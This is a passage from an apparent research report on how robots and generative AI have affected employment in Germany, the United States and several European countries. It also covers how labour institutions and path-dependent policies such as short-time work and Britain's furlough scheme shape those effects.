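Germany's better result fits the idea that unions and works councils protect workers, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Dauth and colleagues therefore compared areas within Germany. Where union membership was above the median, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the growth of manufacturing employment over the 20 years by 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.75 points elsewhere. The increase in workers staying at their original plant was also twice as large in the more unionized areas. Dauth and colleagues warn that these areas may differ in other respects. The gap between 0.26 and 0.75 is also well within the margin of error, so it could be due to chance.

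Even if the gap is real, it explains only the smaller losses in factories. Dismissal rules and works councils can keep people in a plant, but they don't obviously create jobs at IT and cleaning companies. Robots in the car industry accounted for almost all of those service jobs. Robots in other industries reduced factory employment by about as much, but the gain in services was only about a tenth as large. On those figures, services replaced roughly a third of the factory jobs lost to robots outside the car industry.

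Germany's industry mix and exports may therefore matter more than its institutions for the total number of jobs. A car maker that cuts costs can expand a great deal if it sells worldwide, and it then buys more services from local firms. Dauth and colleagues suggest that large export markets increased the gains from car-industry robots. Adjusting for trade with China and Eastern Europe hardly changed their results, but this adjustment leaves out German exports to the rest of the world.

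Germany may also have gained jobs by making the robots. According to the RIETI column, five of the world's 20 largest robot makers are originally German and only one is American. But most jobs making robots would count as manufacturing, so they are a poor explanation for growth in services.

Japan doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) cites research in which robots reduced total employment in the United States but not in Germany or Japan. Japan is a coordinated market economy, but it is also a major car exporter and had eight of the ten largest robot makers, so it fits all of the explanations.

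The difference between the two countries may also be smaller than the two main studies suggest. *Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) compared German industries and areas using firms' own reports of automation as well as the federation's data. It found that robots reduced employment in the most exposed industries and areas, by roughly as much per robot as in the American study. The total effect was small, at about 0.03% slower job growth a year, because robots were rare. German firms also invested in automation largely because they couldn't find enough workers. Firms with unfilled vacancies have less reason to dismiss anyone when they install robots, whatever the country's labor institutions.

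### Works councils and individual plants

The best evidence that institutions matter comes from comparing German plants, which all face the same national laws. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) matched production workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers at similar plants that had no robots.

In plants with a works council, the arrival of robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to remain at the plant three years later. In plants without one, workers were no more likely to stay, and their chance of having any job fell by about 1 point, or about 3 points for those aged 55 and over. Works councils also prevented pay cuts of around 3.5% among older workers and those with routine manual jobs. However, Findeisen and colleagues report in a shorter version of the study that the councils limited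 pay gains for staff outside production.

These effects depended on how easily a firm could replace its workers. Where labor was scarce, plants without a works council kept as many workers as plants with one, presumably because management did not want to lose them.

The matching accounted for plant size, industry, pay and other factors, so this comparison is much fairer than one between Germany and the United States. But employees decide whether to set up a works council, so plants with one may still differ from the others in ways the data don't cover, such as how well managers and workers get along.

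### Does worker representation slow automation?

Economists have traditionally expected unions and works councils to discourage investment, partly because a firm may fear that workers will demand a share of the profits from a machine once it has paid for it. But unions and works councils could also encourage investment by raising wages and making staff more cooperative.

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, about 7% of which used robots. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots than comparable workplaces without one, and 3.8 points more likely to use advanced data analysis tools. The link appeared to work through training, work organization and information sharing rather than conflict, since a history of strikes did not explain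 it.

Larger and better-run firms might be more likely to have both worker representatives and new technology. Belloc and colleagues therefore also looked at Italy, where workers gain the right to set up a representative body once a firm has more than 15 employees. Firms just above and below that size should otherwise be much alike. Representation had no significant effect on whether firms bought robots, but it increased their likelihood of buying advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points. It was also associated with more training and no change in hiring or departures. These results vary with the statistical method, and other Italian rules change at the same firm size, although the researchers tried to account for them.

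German plants with works councils bought no fewer robots than plants without them, but they bought better ones and had larger productivity gains afterwards. They also trained more of their workers, by about 5 percentage points before the robots arrived and about 15 points while the plants were installing them. However, a 2019 study by Genz and colleagues, cited by Belloc and colleagues, found that German works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many people did physically demanding work. That exception is worrying for office workers, because their representatives have less reason to welcome a machine that takes over their tasks.

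Dismissal rules seem to have a different effect from representation. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2021), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, found that among 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016, those with stricter employment protection adopted fewer robots, which resembles Canton's later finding about AI. But they also found that firms use robots to weaken employees' bargaining power, so strong labor can encourage automation as well as hinder it.

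Evidence on whether bargaining systems reduce job losses across whole countries is weaker than the evidence from individual plants, because countries with similar bargaining systems often have similar industries and welfare states too. Leibrecht, Scharler and Zhoufu (2023), in *Automation and unemployment*, classify 37 countries by how strong their unions are and how closely they coordinate bargaining. They argue that these differences help explain why more automation goes with higher unemployment in some countries and lower unemployment in others.

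### Lessons for AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that institutions affect which workers automation harms. A works council that can resist dismissals and press for retraining when firms introduce robots can do the same when they introduce software. If firms again protect current staff by hiring fewer people, young workers could bear much of the harm from generative AI too.

Germany's total employment is a much less reliable guide. Service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots, but generative AI can do much of the work in services, including IT support and administration. If it reduces employment there, it isn't clear which sector would hire the people who can't find work. Factory workers could also move from routine tasks to more abstract ones that robots couldn't do, and young people could go to university instead of starting an apprenticeship. AI can perform many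 abstract tasks, so neither route is as safe as it was. Clerical and sales staff at German manufacturers lost little when robots arrived because their work was hard to automate then, but that no longer protects workers such as claims clerks from AI.

Robots also spread slowly. Their number rose about fourfold in the United States and western Europe between 1993 and 2007, but Benmelech and Zator estimate that they still accounted for less than 0.3% of spending on equipment. A firm had to buy each machine, install it and rebuild part of a production line around it. An insurer, by contrast, can give an AI system to every clerk within weeks, which leaves much less time for retirements and retraining to absorb the change.

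AI's effects are also harder to measure because it reaches more kinds of work. The robot studies could compare places because a town that made cars was much more exposed to robots than a town that relied on banking. Generative AI is useful in both, so researchers now rely more on differences between occupations than between places.

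## Has generative AI affected jobs differently across countries so far?

Researchers have found no sign that generative AI has reduced total employment in any country they have studied closely, but it may already be hurting young people entering occupations exposed to it. In the United States, their employment has fallen well behind that of young people in other occupations. Studies looking for the same gap in Europe have had mixed results.

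### Total employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment at a large sample of American firms. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, which could be a mild slowdown but is not a loss of jobs. Employment grew more slowly in the country as a whole than in the sample, perhaps because the sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout.

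*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found no fall in job postings at American firms or industries that use more AI, though it did not look at particular occupations. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (ILO, 2026) reviewed evidence from seven countries, including Denmark, Germany and the United States, and found that large-scale displacement remains limited.

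### Young workers in the United States

In an earlier version of the same paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and workers into six age groups, then followed employment in each combination before and after ChatGPT's release.

Firms that employ many young programmers may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared exposure groups within the same firm in the same month. Their model, which they estimated separately for each age group, works roughly like this:

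*Expected staff in an exposure group = the firm's usual number in that group × the firm's overall growth × the change specific to that exposure group*

The last term is the result of interest. Suppose a firm's young staff grow from 100 to 125 in the least exposed occupations and from 100 to 105 in the most exposed. The most exposed group is then 16% smaller than if it had kept pace (105/125 = 84%). This decline is only relative, since the firm still has more young people in those occupations than before.

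The relative decline for workers aged 22 to 25 was 13% in data through July 2025 and 16% in data through September 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable decline.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised the paper with data to June 2026, they switched to a simpler headline measure that does not adjust for what is happening at each firm. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The 19% is not comparable with the earlier 16%. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in about a year.

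The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, since those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them any faster than other young workers. Employment losses were largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, judging by records of how they use Anthropic's model Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work alongside AI. Base pay hardly changed.

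Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. After they improved how they match job titles to occupations, their within-firm estimates still pointed to a decline, but the precision varied with which firms they included. This fragility matters for international comparisons because researchers in other countries copied the within-firm method.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation also halves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from 18% to 9%. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be hurting them because it is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect.

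AI-exposed occupations had also been falling since mid-2020, after a boom early in the pandemic. But they were back at their pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points below it, a further drop that is hard to explain as a return to normal.

The biggest doubt is whether the ADP payroll data represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations averaged 13% in the ADP records but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error included zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, adds that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

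### Studies in six European countries

*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) came closest to repeating the American study. It used the same exposure measures and within-firm model, but with tax records that cover practically all private-sector employees. Young people's employment fell slightly, by about the same amount in the least and most exposed occupations. Within firms, young people in exposed occupations did, if anything, slightly better than the others.

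Two studies cover Norway. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found that private-sector employment grew by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI between October 2022 and February 2026, and by 0.3% in the least exposed. There were some signs of a decline among young software developers, but not among young workers in the most exposed occupations as a whole. *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026) found a small, statistically insignificant decline among young workers. The estimates were mostly larger when the analysis assumed that ChatGPT had come out earlier than it did, so at least part of the decline probably reflects older trends.

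*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) did find a decline in Sweden, using a similar within-firm method on records of almost all Swedish employees. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to other occupations at the same employers. The decline averaged only 1% over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, because nearly all of it came in 2024 and 2025. The study failed its pre-trend tests, which means that employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was not moving in parallel before ChatGPT. For young workers, however, the earlier drift was slightly upward, so it cannot explain the later fall.

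*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish surveys of about 25,000 people to official records and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that had not. It rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the limit at 1%. Employers gave people new tasks, such as checking AI output, and some adopters moved into better-paid occupations.

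Klein Teeselink (2025) found that British firms more exposed to AI cut junior positions, but accounts of the size of the cut differ. Lodefalk and colleagues report a 5.8% fall in junior roles, while Kauhanen and Rouvinen report a 0.4% fall for each standard deviation of exposure, a typical difference between firms. In Germany, Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025) found no meaningful displacement on average, but workers with deep expertise gained while those without it, often junior staff, were at greater risk.

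| Country | Study | Data | Period | Young or junior workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records | 2021 to June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers |
| Sweden | Lodefalk and colleagues | Records of almost all employees | 2019 to early 2025 | 5.5% relative decline, with failed pre-trend tests |
| Finland | Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Private-sector tax records | 2021 to September 2025 | No relative decline |
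| Norway | Hernæs and Kostøl | Private-sector employer reports | 2021 to February 2026 | About zero, but imprecise |
| Norway | Facius and Iacono | Employer and employee records | 2015 to March 2025 | Small, insignificant decline |
| Denmark | Humlum and Vestergaard | Surveys linked to official records | To about late 2024 | No effect of adoption on earnings or hours |
| Britain | Klein Teeselink | Résumés and job postings | Ends by 2025 | Fewer junior positions |
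| Germany | Storm and colleagues | Official records and vacancies | Ends by 2025 | No average effect, losses for non-experts |

### Similar institutions, different results

Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark are all coordinated market economies with strong unions and large welfare states, but AI's measured effects on young workers differ among them. The Swedish result resembles the American one, while the Finnish study found no effect using nearly the same method. This suggests that these shared features alone do not determine how AI affects young workers.

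The Nordic results may be less different than they look. Norway's estimate for young workers is imprecise, so it probably can't rule out a decline like Sweden's 1% average. In Denmark, early-career employment in exposed occupations fell much as it did in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard's null result is compatible with this fall, because it shows only that workplaces using chatbots did not drive it.

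The Swedish figure may also be too high because of how the researchers recorded occupations. Their register ends in 2023, so from 2024 onward they gave each worker the most recent occupation on file. A student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 could therefore still count as a shop worker. Such errors seem more likely to strengthen the apparent age pattern than to weaken it, although Lodefalk and colleagues argue that they would weaken it. The new programmer is missing from the exposed group and counted in the less exposed one, and older people are affected less because they change occupation less often. The share of workers with no recorded occupation also rose, from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

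The decline among young Swedes began in the first half of 2024, just after the register ended. Lodefalk and colleagues attribute the timing to the spread of AI tools in companies, which may be right. They also point out that only 13% of young people who entered the labor market in 2023 went into the most exposed occupations, which limits how much newcomers could distort the result. But until someone repeats the study with up-to-date occupation data, the Swedish result is weak evidence that AI has already displaced young workers in a Nordic country.

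### Business cycles, demography and exposure measures

Central banks raised interest rates sharply at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Sweden's central bank started raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so Lodefalk and colleagues could separate the two events in 4.6 million job advertisements. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise, and by about a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, though the second fall could be due to chance.

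Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the gap among young workers. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the American gap unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Norway's central bank also raised its rate from zero to 4.5% between September 2021 and January 2024, but no clear gap opened there.

Demography can explain why the number of young workers fell overall, but not why exposed occupations did worse than others among people of the same age. In Finland, the number of employees over 50 rose by nearly 20% while the number under 30 fell slightly. Finns also start their careers later. Only about 20% of new bachelor's students there come straight from secondary school, compared with more than 90% in the United States, so fewer Finns aged 22 to 25 have started graduate jobs. A study of that age group alone could miss an effect, but Kauhanen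 and Rouvinen also found no gap between exposed and other occupations among 26-to-30-year-olds.

Young people may also be avoiding exposed occupations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a study of Swiss apprenticeships by Goller and colleagues (2025), which found that after ChatGPT's release young people searched much less for places in occupations that demand strong language and thinking skills. The number of contracts signed did not fall immediately, but the quality of applicants for highly exposed apprenticeships fell. If this happens elsewhere, a fall in young people's employment could reflect fewer good applicants as well as fewer openings.

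Researchers don't agree on which occupations are most exposed to AI. The Swedish index puts authors, statisticians, economists and chemical engineers near the top. The American, Finnish and Norwegian studies use a different index, on which the largest of Norway's most exposed occupations are policy administrators, office clerks and sales representatives. When Lodefalk and colleagues applied that index to their job advertisements, more of the decline appeared to follow ChatGPT's release and less appeared to follow the interest rate rise. But the choice of index cannot explain the contrast between Finland and the United States, because both studies used the same one.

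The European data also mostly end in 2025 or earlier, and the American gap has grown since then. Norway's figures, which run to February 2026, are the best check on whether the effect is just arriving later in Europe, and they still show no clear gap. Hernæs and Kostøl now update them monthly on a public website.

### The adoption gap

AI cannot displace many people in a country where few employers use it. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from January and February 2026 in which 43% of workers in the United States and 32% across six European countries used generative AI in their jobs. Within Europe, the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. In 2025, 7% of US firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services, and many more European firms used it for other purposes.

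Differences in the mix of occupations, industries, firm sizes and workers account for 55% of the gap in AI use between American and European workers. Much of the rest is related to management. Workers use AI more at firms with better personnel management, even among similar workers at similar firms in the same country. These firms are also more likely to provide AI tools and encourage their use. According to Sadun (2025), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, employers' encouragement accounts for 80% of the gap that remains after adjusting for the mix of workers and firms. These are correlations, and some employers may encourage AI use because their staff already use it.

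This suggests that dismissal rules, which Canton linked to lower AI use, have little separate effect. They could still affect whether employers encourage AI, since a firm that can't easily reorganize its staff has less to gain from it. Use is fairly high in the Nordic countries, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands and much lower in France and southern Europe, where Coatanlem and Coste estimated that dismissals cost the most. But Eastern Europe lags too, and countries with low use differ from the leaders in many other ways. The pattern does not follow the division between liberal and coordinated economies.

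Low use may help explain small effects in Italy, but not in Norway. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* reports that 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15%. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite official statistics showing that the share of employed people in Finland who used it at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. These surveys used different questions from those of Bick and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable.

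Using AI does not necessarily save much labor. Workers' estimates imply that it saved 2.3% of all working time in the United States and 1.0% to 1.8% in the European countries. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and changes in its employment in either the United States or Europe. Average savings this small would give most firms little reason yet to cut existing staff, whatever their country's institutions.

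### One method on both sides of the Atlantic

In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues avoided many of these differences by applying one method to both the United States and the EU. Their data came mainly from the online résumés of employees at 3,907 large companies in the United States and 2,150 in the EU. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they compared groups within the same firm and month, but sorted people by job seniority instead of age.

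By October 2025, employment in the junior jobs most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 5.3% in the United States and 4.0% in the EU, relative to the least exposed junior jobs. In entry-level jobs, which rank below junior jobs, the declines were 3.1% and 3.2%. Bagnoli and colleagues conclude that the differences between the two regions are too small to show that either has suffered more disruption.

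Their American figures are also far smaller than the 16% decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found with a similar model and payroll data for almost the same period. Part of this gap may come from sorting people by seniority and using a different measure of exposure. Still, changing the data and definitions within one country seems to affect the results more than switching between the United States and Europe. That is a good reason not to attribute the contrast between a 16% decline in the United States and none in Finland to institutions.

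The study's exposure measure draws on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks. Bagnoli and colleagues preferred it to the usual index partly because, in a trial with 30 large companies, employment fell in neat steps from the least to the most exposed jobs. Choosing a measure for that reason makes it more likely to produce the same pattern later. Many multinationals also appear in both samples, and they may follow similar hiring policies everywhere. The study's main limitation is that it treats the EU as one unit, combining Germany, Denmark and Italy, so it can't compare one European regime with another.

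### Evidence for an effect of institutions

A country's type of economy or welfare regime does not yet predict whether employment falls among young people in jobs exposed to AI. There are signs of such a decline in the liberal economies of Britain and the United States and in social democratic Sweden, but not in Finland.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that employment protection may explain the contrast between Finland and the United States. They reason that American firms can quickly replace staff with people who have AI skills, whereas Finnish firms are more likely to retrain staff, freeze hiring or wait for people to leave. They acknowledge that Denmark, where dismissal is fairly easy, does not fit this explanation. Hiring freezes are a bigger problem for it because they would hurt young applicants most, which is why strict protection can shift job losses from current staff to newcomers.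 If Finnish firms had responded to AI this way, young Finns should have done worse than young Americans.

American firms have adjusted mainly by hiring less, even though they can dismiss people cheaply. This may be because enough people leave American jobs each year for firms to shrink a group of workers without layoffs. Young people also bore much of the adjustment when robots arrived in German factories, so this outcome can occur with or without strict dismissal rules.

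Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026), whose results Hernæs and Kostøl briefly report, provide the most direct test of whether institutions matter. Across 39 countries, job postings were lower in occupations or firms more exposed to AI, and the drop was larger where employment protection was stricter. This supports the idea that protection puts more of the burden on job applicants, but a drop in postings does not necessarily mean a drop in employment. Countries with strict protection also differ from others in industry mix and growth, which may explain some of the pattern.

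Studies of firms that adopt AI suggest a contrast between the United States and Denmark. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen's summary, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment at American firms adopting generative AI fell by 9% to 10% relative to other firms, mostly through slower hiring. Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots showed no such effect. The Danish study is easier to compare with this one than with the payroll study, because both compare adopters with non-adopters. But the American study counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its business, so its adopters probably had bigger plans for AI than a Danish office where staff use a chatbot.

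Bagnoli and colleagues also found a difference among more senior staff. In the EU, highly exposed occupations lost ground at the lowest ranks and gained it at the highest. At the largest American companies, exposed occupations lost ground at senior levels as well. Among customer service representatives, junior positions shrank in both regions, while positions one step above them grew in the EU and showed no clear trend in the United States. This pattern also fits the theory, since European institutions that protect established staff better than applicants could produce it. But the correlations are weak, and Bagnoli and colleagues did not test whether dismissal rules, unions or anything else about the two regions explains them.

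## Why do governments tend to reuse the policies they already have?

A government facing a new problem usually already runs an unemployment benefit, a training program or a short-time work scheme, each with staff, computer systems and people who depend on it. Adapting one of these tends to be easier than building something new. Political scientists call this path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make it harder to change course later. If path dependence also shapes responses to AI, countries facing the same layoffs will respond differently because they start from different programs.

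### Costs of leaving an early choice

Pierson (2000) makes the best-known version of the argument in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. Pierson took four mechanisms from the economist Brian Arthur, who had used them to explain why one technology can shut out equally good rivals. Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, can illustrate all four.

Labor and welfare schemes are expensive to set up because governments have to write the law, hire officials and build a payment system. Once a scheme exists, extending it to another industry costs much less than creating a rival scheme. Officials also get better at spotting false claims over time, and employers get used to the forms.

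Coordination effects arise when other organizations fit their own plans around the scheme. German unions and employers have signed industry agreements that raise short-time pay to as much as 90% of normal pay, according to the OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID‑19 crisis* (2021). Those agreements would be of little use without the state scheme. The last mechanism is adaptive expectations, in which people act on what they think others will do. A firm that expects the state to help in the next slump will keep its trained staff instead of planning for layoffs, so it will need the scheme when the slump comes.

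Pierson expects these effects to be strongest in whole sets of institutions that have developed together. Hall and Soskice's idea of institutional complementarity explains why a country's arrangements fit together, and Pierson explains why they last. On this view, national economic systems should be resilient even to major outside shocks.

### The urn

Pierson illustrates the logic with an urn that holds two balls, say one red and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full.

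The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If the ball is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. If the first two balls are blue instead, the chance of red falls to 1/4.

The first draw moves the share of red balls from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 100 balls, each draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level nobody can predict, and a final share near 5% is as likely as one near 50% or 95%.

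Now suppose someone who prefers blue adds ten blue balls. If the urn holds only one ball of each color, as it does at the start, this makes 11 of the 12 balls blue and raises the expected final share of blue to 92%. If the urn already holds 500 balls of each color, the same ten balls raise the expected share only from 50% to 50.5%. Similarly, a small program can have a large effect if it begins before other institutions have adapted to a different one.

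Neither color is better, so the urn also shows how an option can win by luck. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that an inferior option rarely wins in a market, because investors can profit by backing a better one. Pierson replied that this argument is much weaker for politics, whatever its merits for markets.

### Why bad policies can survive

A firm with a bad product loses customers, but a worker who dislikes the national unemployment insurance program cannot switch to another. It is also hard to tell which policies have failed. If unemployment rises after a reform, the cause could be the reform, a recession or something that happened years earlier.

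Politicians also have reasons to keep existing policies. The drawbacks of changing them come immediately, while the benefits often arrive after the next election. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension. Stockman saw no point in using political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also deliberately make programs hard to repeal because they expect their opponents to take power eventually.

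Pierson allows that a government can sometimes jump to a new path by ordering everyone to move at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. But that change was fairly cheap, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to make it together. Pierson doubts that governments will often do this when switching is expensive.

### Policies that create supporters or opponents

Policy feedback is the effect a policy has on the interests and opinions that later sustain or weaken it. Social Security, for example, strengthened its own support. According to Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Franklin Roosevelt chose to finance it from contributions partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later, the populist threat had gone, but the same financing protected the program from conservatives who wanted to cut it. People who have paid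 contributions for years tend to feel they have earned their pensions.

Feedback can also work against a policy. Jacobs and Weaver (2015), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, describe three ways this happens. A policy may impose unforeseen losses on groups organized enough to fight back. Politicians may exploit the fact that voters mind losses more than they value gains. Or new alternatives may enter the debate, so the existing policy no longer looks like the only choice.

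Suppose a government retrains laid-off claims clerks as bookkeepers, and AI then takes over most bookkeeping. The graduates are out of work again, employers stop caring about the certificate, and an opposition party proposes wage insurance instead. The program's failure creates demand for a replacement, but only if people can see it. If the graduates would have found similar jobs anyway, the program has achieved nothing, but few people will notice and it could run for years.

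Many policies have neither effect. Galvin (2020) points out that policies do not automatically build the support they need, and that some never take hold. Most of this research concerns organized groups and politicians. Researchers need surveys to find out whether social programs also change what ordinary voters want.

### Four kinds of gradual change

A policy that nobody can repeal may still change a great deal. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen distinguished several kinds of gradual change in 2005, and Mahoney and Thelen reduced them to four. (Thelen has also studied the different paths by which countries liberalize their economies.)

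Layering means adding new rules beside old ones. When COVID-19 arrived, Denmark and Ireland kept their existing schemes that let firms share reduced hours among staff, and added temporary wage support. Additions can eventually matter more than the original rules. Mahoney and Thelen describe how conservatives in several European countries failed to dismantle public pensions but managed to add voluntary private ones, hoping the balance would shift toward private pensions over time.

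Drift happens when rules stay the same while conditions change. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress then left it there for more than 15 years. Prices rose over that time, so the minimum wage lost real value even though Congress never voted to cut it.

Conversion means using an old institution for a new purpose. Unemployment benefits usually require people to be "actively seeking work," and officials have some freedom to decide what that means. One office might accept a monthly list of applications from a former clerk, while another insists that the clerk take a warehouse job. Short-time work is a larger example, but a less pure one because its rules changed along with its purpose. In the financial crisis of 2008–09, manufacturing accounted for about 80% of its use in France and Germany. During the pandemic, that share was only about 20%, because governments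 were now using the schemes to pay workers at shops and restaurants they had closed. They also made the schemes more generous.

Displacement means replacing old rules with new ones. For example, in 2020 the Netherlands suspended its short-time work scheme and introduced a wage subsidy that depended on how much a firm's sales had fallen.

### The COVID-19 test

The pandemic hit almost every country within weeks and left governments little time to design new policies. If governments tend to reuse existing policies, their responses to the pandemic should show it.

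Many governments relied on existing policies during the COVID-19 crisis. The OECD lists 14 countries that already had a general short-time work scheme, meaning one with no significant limit on how far a firm could cut hours. Eleven of them, including Germany, France and Italy, relied on that scheme. Portugal and Turkey added temporary schemes, and only the Netherlands set aside its existing one. In France, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy, short-time work covered 30% or more of employees at its peak. Across the OECD, job retention schemes of all kinds supported about 60 million jobs in April 2020, around 20% of employment and more than ten times as many as in the global financial crisis.

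The United States relied on unemployment benefits more than any other OECD country. Although 26 states had work-sharing programs, few workers were on them, and Congress mainly increased unemployment benefits and made them available to more people. At the peak in the summer of 2020, the Labor Department counted more than 30 million claims a week, although backlogs and duplicate claims inflated the total. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60 million workers on job retention schemes, because those workers still had contracts with their employers, while most of the Americans had lost their jobs, at least temporarily. The United States also tried something new, the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small and medium-sized firms and forgave the loans if they kept paying their staff.

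Other results fit the theory less well. Countries with stricter dismissal rules had made more use of job retention schemes in the financial crisis, but in 2020 the OECD found no such link with either dismissal rules or bargaining systems. Use depended on how strict the lockdown was and how far output fell. Five of the six economies that Hall and Soskice classify as liberal set up large new schemes to keep people in their jobs, the exception being the United States. New Zealand's covered 66% of employees, a larger share than in any country with an established short-time work scheme.

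Existing institutions therefore seem to have influenced the form of support much more than its scale. Even the form has a simpler explanation, since short-time work suited a crisis in which most jobs were likely to return. Germany might have chosen it in 2020 without having used it before.

### Britain's furlough scheme

Britain had no tradition of short-time work, yet it announced a furlough scheme on March 20, 2020, three days before its first national lockdown. The state paid up to 80% of the wages of employees whom firms sent home, to a maximum of £2,500 a month. *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023), by HM Treasury and the tax authority, HMRC, reports that officials designed the scheme within days and opened it to applications a month later. It supported 11.7 million jobs in total and cost about £70 billion. At its peak it covered 8.9 million people, according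 to City A.M.'s *2021 in review*.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, called furlough the most radical economic policy in Britain's response to Covid-19. Under Pierson's argument, such a policy would be unexpected in a liberal economy, but two details make it more consistent with his theory.

First, HMRC, the tax authority, ran Britain's scheme on the system that employers already used to report their payrolls, according to a report by a UK parliamentary committee. The most expensive part of a new program was therefore already in place, and Britain did not have to create a new institution, as it would to introduce German-style works councils.

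Furlough also didn't last. It closed in September 2021, when it still supported 1.14 million jobs, and its end had very little effect on unemployment. Firms knew it was temporary, so they had little reason to reorganize around it, and no lasting organization formed to defend it. The Institute for Government backed closing it on time even if many jobs still depended on it. New Zealand and Estonia had ended their own schemes by September 2020.

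Furlough may have ended simply because the lockdowns did. If so, its closure is weak evidence about whether a departure from national tradition can survive. A fairer test would be a new policy that people still needed after the emergency.

Britain at least still has the experience of running the scheme. The government's evaluation estimates that the scheme kept about 4 million more people in work, and the Institute for Government's estimate of people protected from unemployment was twice as high. The evaluation also draws lessons for future emergencies. Although the government was assessing its own policy, officials and employers now know that such a scheme can work, and a future government could bring it back faster than the original was created.

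### Predictions for AI policy

If the theory is right, governments will mostly extend old programs to people displaced by AI. Germany would probably turn to short-time work early, and the United States would probably extend unemployment benefits before paying firms to keep their staff. Existing agencies would usually run new measures alongside old ones, using the same records. Small programs that start before job losses become large would probably have more influence than bigger ones that come later, provided they attract organized support.

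Short-time work would be an especially informative test of path dependence because it suits permanent automation poorly. The OECD warns that job retention schemes should not support firms with structural difficulties, since this can keep workers from moving to better jobs. An insurer whose AI now processes claims will not need its clerks back when the economy recovers. If Germany paid for short-time work in such cases anyway, that would be better evidence of path dependence than its use of the policy in 2020, because the policy's usefulness could not explain the choice.

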